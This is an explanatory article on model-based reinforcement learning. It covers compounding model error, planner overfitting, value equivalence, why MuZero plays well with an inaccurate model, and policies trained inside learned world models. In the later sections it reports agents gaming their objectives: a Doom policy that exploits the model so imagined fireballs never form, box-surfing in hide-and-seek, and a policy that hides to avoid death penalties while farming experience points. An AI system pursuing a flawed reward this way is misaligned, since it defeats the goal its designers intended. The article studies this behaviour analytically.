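- δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that no sensible player reaches. If both the game and the model are deterministic, each prediction is either right or completely wrong. A single wrong one makes δ equal to 1, and the safe horizon at ε = 1 drops to 2 steps.
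- A tolerance of 1 means the largest reward for a single step. If the whole game pays at most 1, as the shortcut game does, no two policies can differ by more than 1 and the guarantee is empty. At a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.07, the safe horizon is 1.8 steps. The shortcut game has no reversal of that size with fewer than 7 steps (a rough comparison, since the game has no discount).
- A reversal counts only if both differences exceed the tolerance. An agent may prefer the worse policy by a hair in its model and lose more than ε in the real game. The limit on the loss is 2B, so a tolerance of 1 allows a loss of up to 2.

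### Compounding error

Both limits assume that δ also holds for the states that the model generates. In practice, researchers usually train and test a model on real states, and its accuracy there may not carry over to states it predicts. To predict several steps ahead, a model must use its first prediction as the input for its second. If the first prediction is slightly wrong, the second starts from a state that may never occur in the game, and its error is often larger (*compounding error*).

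*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and gains 10 for a hit, plus another 10 for hitting the column that contains the target's moving bullseye. The model has to predict each pixel from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, the image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't predict its next position, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

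The misplaced bullseyes matter even though an agent can earn points without aiming at them. In the model with the lowest possible one-step error, they produced images unlike any in training. The next predictions were worse, and within a few steps whole targets tended to disappear. An agent that planned with this model would have little reason to fire.

Talvitie also describes a model that makes the same one-step errors on real images but recovers when given one of its own faulty images. That model is useful for planning, but a test that compares one-step predictions on real images can't distinguish it from the useless one.

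Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the game side by side and train the model to predict the real next state from its own, possibly faulty, current state. In games of chance, this can make the model less accurate. If the game's coin lands heads and the model's lands tails, the model should predict that its own coin will stay on tails, but it is trained to predict heads. His guarantees therefore cover only deterministic games. MuZero's training has a somewhat similar effect over five steps, because the dynamics function receives its own predicted hidden states as input.

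Errors may also compound faster in some positions than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that estimates the model's cumulative error around each state and plans further ahead where that error is small. The agent needed less experience to learn its policies than the methods it was compared with.

### The selection effect

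An agent that picks the best-looking of many options favours those the model overrates. Suppose ten moves are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The move with the highest estimate is overrated by about 0.15 on average, even though the model has no general bias. With a hundred moves, the figure is about 0.25.

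As long as the moves are equally good, this only makes the agent disappointed. Now suppose that one move is better than the others by 0.1. With two moves to choose from, the agent picks the better one 76 per cent of the time, but with ten it does so only 34 per cent of the time. More options give the errors more chances to push a worse move to the top. (Independence makes this example severe. A learned model will often make similar errors about similar moves, and an error that two moves share can't reverse their order.)

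Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for whole policies and call it *planner overfitting*. They split the loss from planning with a restricted set of policies into two parts. The first is how far the best policy in the set falls short of the best policy overall. The second is at most twice the model's largest error in the value of any policy in the set. Adding policies never increases the first part and never lowers the limit on the second, so an agent with a poor model may play better if it considers fewer policies.

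### Planning less far ahead

One way to consider fewer policies is to plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the score. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed why this can help in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. For a game with fixed rewards, they asked how many deterministic policies could be optimal under at least one transition function. At a discount of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal if no two actions tie for the highest reward in a state. The number never falls as the discount rises. In a game with ten states and two actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies unless the player can get the highest reward in every state.

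Their limit on the loss has two terms. If the agent plans with discount γ, the score uses the higher discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and the model comes from n observations of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − η the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}$$

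$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls as the horizon grows. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with the horizon but shrinks with more data.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games with ten states, two actions and a scoring discount of 0.99. As they raised the planning discount, the return in the estimated model kept rising, while the return in the real game rose and then fell. The best planning discount was higher when the model was estimated from more data. The limit is much too cautious. When Arumugam and colleagues evaluated it for similar games, it gave 0 as the best discount whenever there were fewer than about 50,000 observations of each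 action in each state. In their experiments, however, an intermediate discount was best even with 5 to 50 short sequences of play.

Arumugam and colleagues also had the agent plan as though a fixed share of its moves would be random, which makes it harder to fit a plan to the model's errors. A moderate amount of randomness was best, and the best amount fell as the model improved, almost a mirror image of the results for the discount.

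In the shortcut game, a planning discount can cancel the model's error. If the agent multiplies the prize by 0.928 for each step of the shortcut, each step counts for 0.97 × 0.928 ≈ 0.9, and the agent chooses correctly at every length. The discount acts as an extra chance of failure, which offsets the model's overestimate of the chance of success. An agent with the correct model would play worse with this discount, because it would leave when the shortcut has 3 or 4 steps. So an agent that has the wrong model and also departs from the real goal by discounting can play better than an agent with only one of these faults.

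### Value equivalence

A model can also be wrong about a great deal and still support perfect play, because much of what happens in a game has no effect on the return. The colour of the sky in a racing game is an example. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. One step of evaluation replaces v with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of v at the next state:

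$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

A model is *value equivalent* to the game, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if this step gives the same result with the model as with the true rules for every policy and function in those sets. A larger set of policies or functions means fewer models qualify. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies.

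A small model has to leave out some details, and training it to predict the next state doesn't ensure that it keeps the ones that matter for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that such training can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared it with training for value equivalence on small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained each model on random play, used the model to learn a policy, and tested that policy in the real task. Training for value equivalence generally led to better play, especially when they restricted the model's size.

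In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) changed the condition to refer only to real values. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each of them the correct value in every state. Many different models can meet this condition, even for the set of all policies. In the model, features that never affect value, such as the colour of the sky, can change in any way. A model of the river game that always predicts the average reward for fording also qualifies, although it is wrong about every crossing.

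Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives all deterministic policies their correct values, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real game. This holds because some deterministic policy is always optimal, and correct values rank the deterministic policies correctly. The model's values for policies that randomise may still be wrong.

The guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is missing from the set. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it enough that the agent chooses a worse one. Suppose a model of a five-step shortcut assigns all the risk to the first step, which succeeds with probability 0.59, and treats the other four steps as certain. All five probabilities are wrong, but the shortcut's value from the start is still correct at 0.59, and the agent correctly leaves by the exit.

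Now add a side door after the first step that pays 0.8. Taking one step and leaving by the side door is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, more than the exit. In the model it is worth only 0.47, so the agent still takes the exit and loses 0.12. The model was good enough for the two original policies but not for the new one. (Proper value equivalence would have excluded this model from the beginning, because after the first step it values the rest of the shortcut at 1 instead of 0.66.)

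Value equivalence is sufficient for optimal play but not necessary. The original model overrates the four-step shortcut by 0.229, but the agent still chooses correctly. Optimal play requires only that the policy with the highest value in the model be one of the best in the real game.

Grimm and colleagues also argue that MuZero's training roughly pushes its model towards proper value equivalence, because reducing MuZero's loss lowers an upper limit on the model's error in estimating the values of policies, under mild assumptions. That argument covers the policies MuZero trains on, and *What model does MuZero learn?* reports that the trained model is less accurate for policies that differ more from them.

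## Why does MuZero play well with an inaccurate model?

A value-equivalent model would let MuZero plan well whatever else the model got wrong, and training pushes MuZero's model toward value equivalence. But the trained model is not value-equivalent. *What model does MuZero learn?* reports that it gives inaccurate evaluations of even the agent's own play a few moves ahead. Yet MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it outscored R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

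Researchers have offered several explanations. The policy prior may keep the search in positions where the model is accurate, or errors may cancel when the search averages many predictions. The policy may already be so good that search improves it little. Or the model may help mainly by giving the network a better description of each position. Each explanation has some evidence, but the evidence comes from different games.

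### Measuring the model's errors

The experiments in *What model does MuZero learn?* used 30 agents for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 for a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The researchers took a position and a sequence of h actions, and compared the rewards that the game gives with the rewards that the model predicts:

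$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

This measure leaves out the learned value estimates, so any error comes from the model's reward predictions.

When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with their length, even within the lengths used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The model is therefore not value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

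Next, the researchers tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to play them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three games and throughout training, and the pattern seemed to become stronger with more training, possibly because the agent had settled on fewer moves by then.

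They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate policies from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate about the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a deeper search can't find a good policy if the model doesn't assign it a high value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between stages was clearer.

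In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues examined the hidden states instead. They trained one agent for each of five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (where five stones in a row win), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent had an extra network, a *decoder*, that turned a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They fed the model the moves of a real game and compared the decoded pictures with the real positions.

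In the decoded pictures of Go and Gomoku, the stones stayed in place for several steps but were blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from pictures decoded from the real screen, before the model had predicted anything. When the model ran through a whole game after seeing only the start, the decoded board games still followed the real ones closely. The decoded Atari games diverged from the real ones, although predictions made five steps ahead stayed close.

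A poor picture may come from the decoder rather than the model. Guei and colleagues varied how strongly training rewarded good pictures in Breakout. The pictures were mostly wrong at low settings and much better at high ones, but the scores showed no clear trend. Among agents trained with the same extra loss to keep the hidden states consistent, the two with the worst pictures scored slightly higher than the two with the best (about 383 on average, against 359). So the pictures can suggest where a model goes wrong, but they are a poor measure of how well the agent plays.

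### The policy prior as a restraint

If the model is least accurate about moves that the agent rarely makes, a search that avoids those moves also avoids the worst errors. MuZero's policy prior steers the search away from rare moves because it learns to imitate the moves that earlier searches selected.

*What model does MuZero learn?* tests how much this matters by replacing the prior with a uniform one, which gives every move the same probability. It also removes the value network, so that the network's errors cannot affect the search, and instead estimates each new position by playing random moves inside the model. For comparison, it runs the same search with the game's true rules.

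- In Cart Pole, search without the prior worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the true rules.
- In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.
- With the prior restored, search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations. The gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the true rules.
- In Breakout, search with the prior improved with more simulations but never beat the prior alone.

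Lunar Lander gives clearer evidence against the model than Breakout does. In Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt search in the learned model more than search with the true rules. This was not the case in Breakout, so the failure there could be due as much to the difficulty of searching without guidance as to the model's errors.

In Cart Pole, the researchers tested directly whether the prior keeps the search in situations like those the model was trained on. After 2,000 training steps, the model's error along the lines the search had explored was smaller with the prior than without it. They report this test only for Cart Pole, the simplest of the three games, and only early in training.

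The restraint weakens as the search gets longer. The search always follows the action with the highest score, and each visit lowers that action's bonus. As a result, the scores of the actions it visits level off near a common value α. If N is the total number of visits and c is the slowly changing last bracket of the selection formula, each action's share of the visits is roughly

$$\frac{N(a)}{N}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{\alpha-\bar Q(a)}$$

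As N grows, the first factor shrinks. The shares must still add up to 1, so α falls towards the highest average return, and the action with that return takes a growing share. Suppose that a familiar move has a prior of 0.9 and an average return of 0.5, while a rare move has a prior of 0.1 and an average return of 0.6 because the model overrates it. After 50 simulations the rare move has about 9 visits, but after 800 it has about 495, and the agent will usually play it. *What model does MuZero learn?* cites a more general result from Grill and colleagues (2020), that the visit counts track a compromise between high estimated return and staying close to the prior.

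The prior also protects against bad value estimates. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, tries every action in turn, and picks the move with the highest estimate. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the game's real simulator replaced the learned model. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, an agent that used five simulations to try each of the five actions once did much worse than an agent that followed its prior. The simulator made no mistakes, so the fault must lie in the value estimates. Like the model, they are apparently least reliable for moves that the agent seldom plays.

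Search without the prior failed in both experiments. It failed in an inaccurate model even with the value network removed, and inaccurate values made it fail even with the correct model. MuZero plays well despite both faults because its search seldom strays far from what its policy would do anyway.

This counts against the literal form of the model-relative prediction. A long search without the prior would find only roughly the moves with the highest expected return under MuZero's own model, because it rated positions by random play. In Lunar Lander, that search fails, while the complete agent does far better. An observer who had a copy of the model but not the prior would therefore predict much worse play than MuZero's.

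### Impossible positions in the search tree

The search can still reach positions that the rules forbid. Guei and colleagues decoded the hidden states in a search tree from a Gomoku game. In one branch, the search placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, the search continued after Black had already won, and White completed five in a row as well. The decoder produced clear pictures of the legal positions in the tree and blurry pictures of the impossible ones.

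White's belated five in a row did not change the predicted value, which still favoured Black. To see how long the values stay accurate, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training and ran the model for 100 steps past the end of each. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps, twice as many as the model is trained to predict. A search that runs slightly past the end of a game therefore usually returns the right winner.

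Search trees contain more such positions when the search is longer or the game is close to its end, when few legal continuations remain. But the study doesn't measure how often an illegal stone changes the agent's move. The single decoded tree shows that these lines occur, and the test on finished games covers only one of the two kinds.

### Do the errors cancel?

MuZero rates a move by the average value of all the simulations that pass through it, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. Guei and colleagues tested this on positions from real games. They averaged the model's predicted values over 1, 15 or 30 consecutive positions and compared this with the average of the network's values when it is given the actual positions. In the board games, 15 is about the average depth of a search tree with 400 simulations.

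In Go, the averages were much more accurate than the single predictions, probably because the model overrated some positions and underrated others. Gomoku showed a similar trend. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the model was off in the same direction at every step.

Both results are expected from simple statistics. Averaging 15 independent errors of similar size typically leaves an error about a quarter as large as one of them (1/√15 ≈ 0.26), while averaging 15 identical errors leaves the error unchanged. A shared error may still be harmless, because it doesn't change the order of the moves.

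Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. The average return of move i is $\mu_i+\Delta_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the true expected return and $\Delta_i$ is the average error. For a standard form of tree search, the chance of picking a wrong move is guaranteed to fall to zero as the number of simulations grows. The guarantee still holds with these errors if every $\Delta_i$ also shrinks to zero.

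It is an open question whether the errors do shrink. The measurements follow the moves of real games, where the model is most accurate, but the argument needs the errors to cancel for the alternatives too. The comparison also uses the network's own estimates as the standard, so it can't detect mistakes that the network makes even when given the real position. Averaging may well explain why noisy predictions do little harm in Go, but it can't correct a systematic error. If the model consistently overrates one bad move, $\Delta_i$ for that move never vanishes, and more simulations only strengthen the agent's preference for it.

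### What a longer search adds

If the model's errors mattered a great deal, longer searches should expose them. Researchers have therefore taken trained agents and changed the number of simulations per move:

| Study | Game | Simulations in training | Effect of more simulations in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Stronger, up to 100 times the thinking time |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | 50 | Levels off at about 100, then falls slightly |
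| Guei and colleagues | 9×9 Go, Gomoku | 16 | Stronger |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | 18 | No change |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pacman | 18 | Weaker after some thousands |
| *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* | Acrobot, Sokoban | 50, 25 | Slightly stronger |
| *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* | Minipacman | 10 | Weaker |

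The full-size Go agent is the best evidence that a learned model can support real lookahead. It trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds per move, it kept pace with AlphaZero, which had the exact rules and the same thinking time. If errors had accumulated deeper in the tree, MuZero should have fallen behind.

Search improves play much less in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models are less accurate, which fits the decoded pictures. But MuZero also played well there with a single simulation, when it just follows its prior. By the end of training, the policy seems to have learned most of what search could add. Pong is an extreme case, because the agent reaches the best possible score at every search budget.

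*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* helps show whether search adds little because the model is inaccurate or because the policy leaves little to gain. In seven tasks (two Atari games, Minipacman, Sokoban and three simulated bodies to control), search at play time improved the score by a median of only 7.4 percentage points over no search. With 625 simulations, the agents did 4.7 points worse than with their usual 10 to 50. When the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model, with 25, 125 or 625 simulations, scores rose by a median of about 2 points over the usual agent. They should have risen sharply if model errors had been the main obstacle.

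Ms. Pacman was an exception. With the real simulator and 625 simulations, the score more than doubled, so the policy was clearly not close to its best. But some of the gain came from information in the simulator that the screen doesn't show to players, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

These results seem to conflict with those from Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where the true rules helped search a great deal. The value network probably explains the difference. When search estimates values by random play inside the model, every simulation depends on a long chain of predictions. A value network lets the search stop after a few steps, so the model's errors affect it less.

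Search helps even less in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman whose ghosts move at random, and tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores dropped sharply. With the real simulator, which was accurate on the new mazes, the gains were larger, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and the decline began only at 3,125 simulations. But the policy and values were still inaccurate on the new mazes, and even with the simulator the agents scored far below what they would have achieved by training on those mazes.

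### Search during training

Most of the benefit of MuZero's search comes before the agent plays its test games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* compares five versions of the agent in eight tasks, the seven above and 9×9 Go. The scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the full MuZero:

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Only to choose moves in the training games | 66.7 |
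| Only to set the targets that the policy learns from | 68.5 |
| For both, but not in the test games | 90.3 |
| For both, and in the test games | 100 |

Of the games tested, only Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging a double pendulum upright, gained much from search. The version without deep search still looked one step ahead to set its targets.

MuZero doesn't need an elaborate search. In most of the eight tasks, limiting the depth of the search tree during training made little difference, and a depth of two steps was enough for reasonable play even in Go and Sokoban. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a Ms. Pacman agent with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the eight actions once, and it still learned an effective policy. When they removed the search and trained the same network by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, the network learned more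 slowly and ended with a much lower score.

A model with many errors can be useful in training because each search has to improve the policy only a little. The constant refitting that Lu and colleagues describe then corrects the model near the new policy. The experiments with models from different stages of training are consistent with this, since each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. An early model that can't predict expert play does little harm, because it will have been refitted by the time the agent plays like an expert.

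In many Atari games, the trained agent's moves come largely from its policy. The policy may still favor a bad move because of an earlier error in the model that the current model no longer contains. Inspecting the current model would then not explain the move.

### The model as a representation

*What model does MuZero learn?* proposes that the model may help the network represent values and policies, and may contribute little as a simulator. To predict rewards, values and moves five steps ahead, the network has to extract features of the position that a network without this task might miss. Applying the dynamics function also adds computation, much as extra layers would. On this view, the hidden states don't need to follow the real game closely, as long as they lead to good values and moves.

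The proposal is speculative, as the paper states, but some results fit it. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although its network did less computation per position (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may deepen the network's analysis of the position, with the search tree storing the intermediate results.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the view that the model is mainly a representation. For example, the Go agent improves when its search runs a hundred times longer than in training, which suggests that in Go the model seems to work as a simulator in the ordinary sense.

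The comparison of the five versions doesn't settle the question either, because the version without deep search trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while the others trained theirs to predict five. Some of its weaker play may therefore come from a poorer representation rather than the lack of deep search. Testing an agent that trained on five-step predictions but never searched deeply would separate these two causes, but none of the five versions fits that description.

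The importance of each explanation depends on the game. In full-size Go, the model is good enough for long searches, and averaging probably removes some of the remaining noise. In most of the Atari and control tasks, the trained policy accounts for nearly all of the performance, and the prior keeps the search from replacing the policy's good actions with worse ones. Of the four explanations, the prior has the most direct support, because removing it makes the agents fail.

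### Small agents and full-size ones

Much of the evidence about the model's errors comes from small agents. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, the hidden state for Cart Pole is 8 numbers, and training took about three hours on eight ordinary processors. Guei and colleagues used networks with two or three blocks of layers, compared with 16 in the original MuZero, and trained them with 16 or 18 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues, by contrast, used 1,000 specialised chips for each board game just to play the training games.

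The small Ms. Pacman agent averaged about 4,500 points, compared with about 243,000 for the original. In Breakout, the averages were 359 and 864. The comparison is a little unfair to the small agents, because their averages come from training games, which include exploratory moves. A human tester scored about 7,000 in Ms. Pacman, so studying the small agent's hidden states in that game can't explain superhuman play.

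The decoding also covered only one agent per game, and MuZero's results can vary widely between training runs. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the full-size agent ten times on the Atari game Q\*bert, the mean score was about 237,000 with a standard deviation of 193,000. Another training run on Breakout might have produced an agent whose decoded pictures included the ball.

The agents in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* lie in between, with a median score of about 45,000 in Ms. Pacman. At all three scales, longer search brings little or no gain in most of the Atari games tested. In Go, researchers tried longer searches only with the small agents and the full-size one, and both gained steadily. That pattern probably doesn't depend on network size, though the size of the errors and how long a search must be before they do harm may well.

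### Games of chance

Chess, Go, shogi and the standard Atari simulator are all deterministic. In a game of chance, MuZero predicts only one continuation for each move, so it cannot plan a separate reply to each possible outcome.

Suppose a player can either take 0.7 points or toss a coin. After the toss, the player sees the coin and scores 1 point for naming the side that is up, so tossing is worth 1 point. Suppose also that a deterministic model is trained on games in which the player names a side at random. The model has one hidden state for "the coin has landed", and in that state it predicts 0.5 points for either answer. The search therefore values tossing at 0.5 points and chooses the 0.7.

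The value network can partly make up for this. If the agent tosses the coin often enough in training, it learns to name the side it sees, and the learned value of a tossed coin rises towards 1. A search that stops just after the toss then gets the right answer. This may be one reason the original MuZero, which cannot represent luck, still does fairly well in some games of chance.

Stochastic MuZero gives the search tree a branch for each random outcome. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes a tree in which decision nodes alternate with chance nodes. At a decision node, the search picks an action in the usual way. At a chance node, it samples an outcome using the model's probabilities. In backgammon, a chance node represents the board after one player has moved and before the other has rolled the dice.

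The agent isn't given the possible outcomes. During training, an extra network maps each outcome in the real game to one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to predict how likely each code is and what follows from it. During play, the next outcome is unknown, so the search relies on the predicted probabilities.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* reports average scores in the puzzle 2048 of about 300,000 for the original MuZero, 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero, and 500,000 for AlphaZero, which uses an exact simulator of the game. At this level of rounding, representing chance closed the whole gap in score between the learned model and the true rules. The most important difference between the two MuZero agents is how they handle chance, so this is unusually direct evidence of how much one flaw in a model can lower the score.

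In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero outplayed the "Grandmaster" setting of GNUbg, a strong conventional program. GNUbg looks three moves ahead and examines several million positions on average, while Stochastic MuZero used a far smaller search. Stochastic MuZero also played better with more simulations, as the original MuZero does in Go. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* reports that Stochastic MuZero matched the original at Go, so the ability to represent chance did not weaken its play in a game without chance.

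In Go, the model puts all the probability on a single learned outcome. In backgammon, it uses 21 outcomes, the number of different rolls of two dice. The count alone doesn't prove that the probabilities are right (a double should have a 1 in 36 chance, and any other roll 1 in 18), but an agent whose model had badly skewed dice would probably struggle to beat GNUbg.

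## What happens when a policy is trained only inside the model?

MuZero and DreamerV3 keep playing the real game while they train. A policy trained entirely inside the model gets no correction from the real game until it plays that game. Researchers have tried this in Doom, a battle game with ten heroes, and Minecraft. Some of the policies played no better than random, while others played well.

### The Doom agent

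In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario of the shooting game Doom in which monsters across the room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

The model was trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second, recurrent network learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The policy was a weighted sum of the compressed image and the recurrent network's memory, with only 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm tried many settings of these weights inside the model and favoured those that kept the player alive longest.

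In early experiments, the policy used effects of movement that don't exist in Doom. In some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that put it out.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the policy can exploit the model. The model learned from random play, so a policy that moves differently can reach situations where the model's predictions are wrong. The policy also receives the recurrent network's memory as input, like a player who can see the game engine's internal state. This makes it easier to find movements that lead the model to predict a favourable future.

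*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case in a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, and groups it with others where the agent pursued the specified goal by exploiting a flawed environment. Another case in this group is a game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to surf on boxes because of a quirk in the physics engine. But box surfing wins the game as its programmers built it, while the fireball trick wins nothing in the real Doom, where the player gets hit.

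### Why a noisier model transferred better

The recurrent network predicts several possible continuations with a probability for each, and the simulation draws one at random. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the policy at five temperatures and tested it over 100 real games each time. (The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations across games.)

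| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the two policies with almost perfect scores in the model played no better than chance.

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulation almost always draws the likeliest continuation, in which no monster fires, so the player survives whatever it does. The evolutionary algorithm then has almost no basis for preferring one policy to another. This failure differs from the fireball trick, where the policy learned particular actions that made the model simulate the game wrongly, but both produce a high score in the model and a low one in the game.

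At a higher temperature, fireballs appear in the model, so dodging them improves the policy's score. The extra noise also makes it harder to find a policy that works by manipulating the model. At a temperature of 1.15, the model is harder than the real game, and the policy scores better in the game than it did in training. At 1.30, the model is so hard that the policy learns less, although its results vary less from game to game. Arumugam and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of randomness worked best when their agent planned as though some of its moves would be random.

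Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing the temperature by those scores would mean picking 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Although the policy trained only inside the model, finding the temperature that worked required results from the real game.

The model whose policy transferred to the real game was not especially accurate, and couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber expected recordings of random play to be enough only for simple games, because random play never reaches most of a difficult game. For difficult games, they proposed a loop in which the policy plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the policy trains in the improved model.

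### A game with ten heroes

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, ran a loop of this kind on a much larger game. Two teams of five heroes, Radiant and Dire, fight along three lanes defended by towers, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. The game has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 time steps, or ticks. The learned policy controls all five heroes on one side. Its opponent, referred to here as the reference player, is a network that comes with the game.

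Kieto's world model takes in the position, health and other properties of every unit, together with the actions of all ten heroes, and predicts the game's state at the next tick rather than an image of it. Hand-written rules supply a few things, such as when new units appear. Much as Talvitie recommended, the model runs on its own predictions during training, in this case for up to 4,096 ticks.

The policy trained on imagined games of 1,400 ticks, whereas Dreamer's rollouts were 15 steps long. Real games provided new recordings for the world model and results for choosing between versions of the policy, but they were not used to update the policy directly.

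The final policy won 421 of 600 real games as Radiant, or 70.2 per cent, and none as Dire. Radiant has the advantage between these players, winning every game when the reference player plays itself. Those wins take about 2,270 ticks, while the trained policy needs about 5,540 to win, so it isn't stronger than the reference player. But playing Radiant isn't enough to win, because an untrained policy lost or failed to finish all 300 of its Radiant games.

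Kieto measured the win rate as Radiant at several stages of the project:

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The game's own reward and short imagined games | 0% |
| Long imagined games and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines for training the policy | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, and extra rewards for progress | 33.7% |
| Continuous retraining of the model on new real games | 53.0% |
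| No penalty for deaths, and a limit on how far the policy can stray | 70.2% |

The stages are separate experiments, so the differences between them only roughly indicate what each change contributed. The largest gain came with halving the reward value of experience points, which partly offset the model's error of awarding too many of them for safe play. As with the discount in the shortcut game, deliberately changing the goal can improve play when the model is wrong.

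### Collapses that the model's scores did not show

Without the last change in the table, training kept collapsing. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games as Radiant, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The two runs needed a total of nine resets. A lower learning rate made each update smaller, but the collapse still took about as many updates.

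Kieto looked for a warning sign by correlating several quantities with the number of real wins during a collapse. None of those measured inside the model would have given a reliable warning. Their correlations were 0.23 for reward, 0.29 for experience points, 0.16 for deaths, −0.10 for the state of the policy's own towers and −0.37 for the randomness of the policy's moves. In the real games, the correlation with wins was 0.84 for kills and 0.82 for deaths.

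The policy was dying less because it had stopped fighting, and its games ran to the time limit, which counts as not winning. Hiding scored well in the model because it avoided the penalty for dying and still earned too many experience points. The model thus favoured policies that did worse in the real game, the kind of reversal that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines as model exploitation.

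The rewards may also be partly responsible, however. The policy was maximising a mixture of rewards for winning, destroying towers, killing heroes and gaining experience, minus a penalty for deaths. A policy that hides could score well on that mixture even under the true rules. Scoring the hiding policy's real games with the same rewards would test this, but Kieto doesn't report this comparison. Removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, which suggests that the rewards contributed to it.

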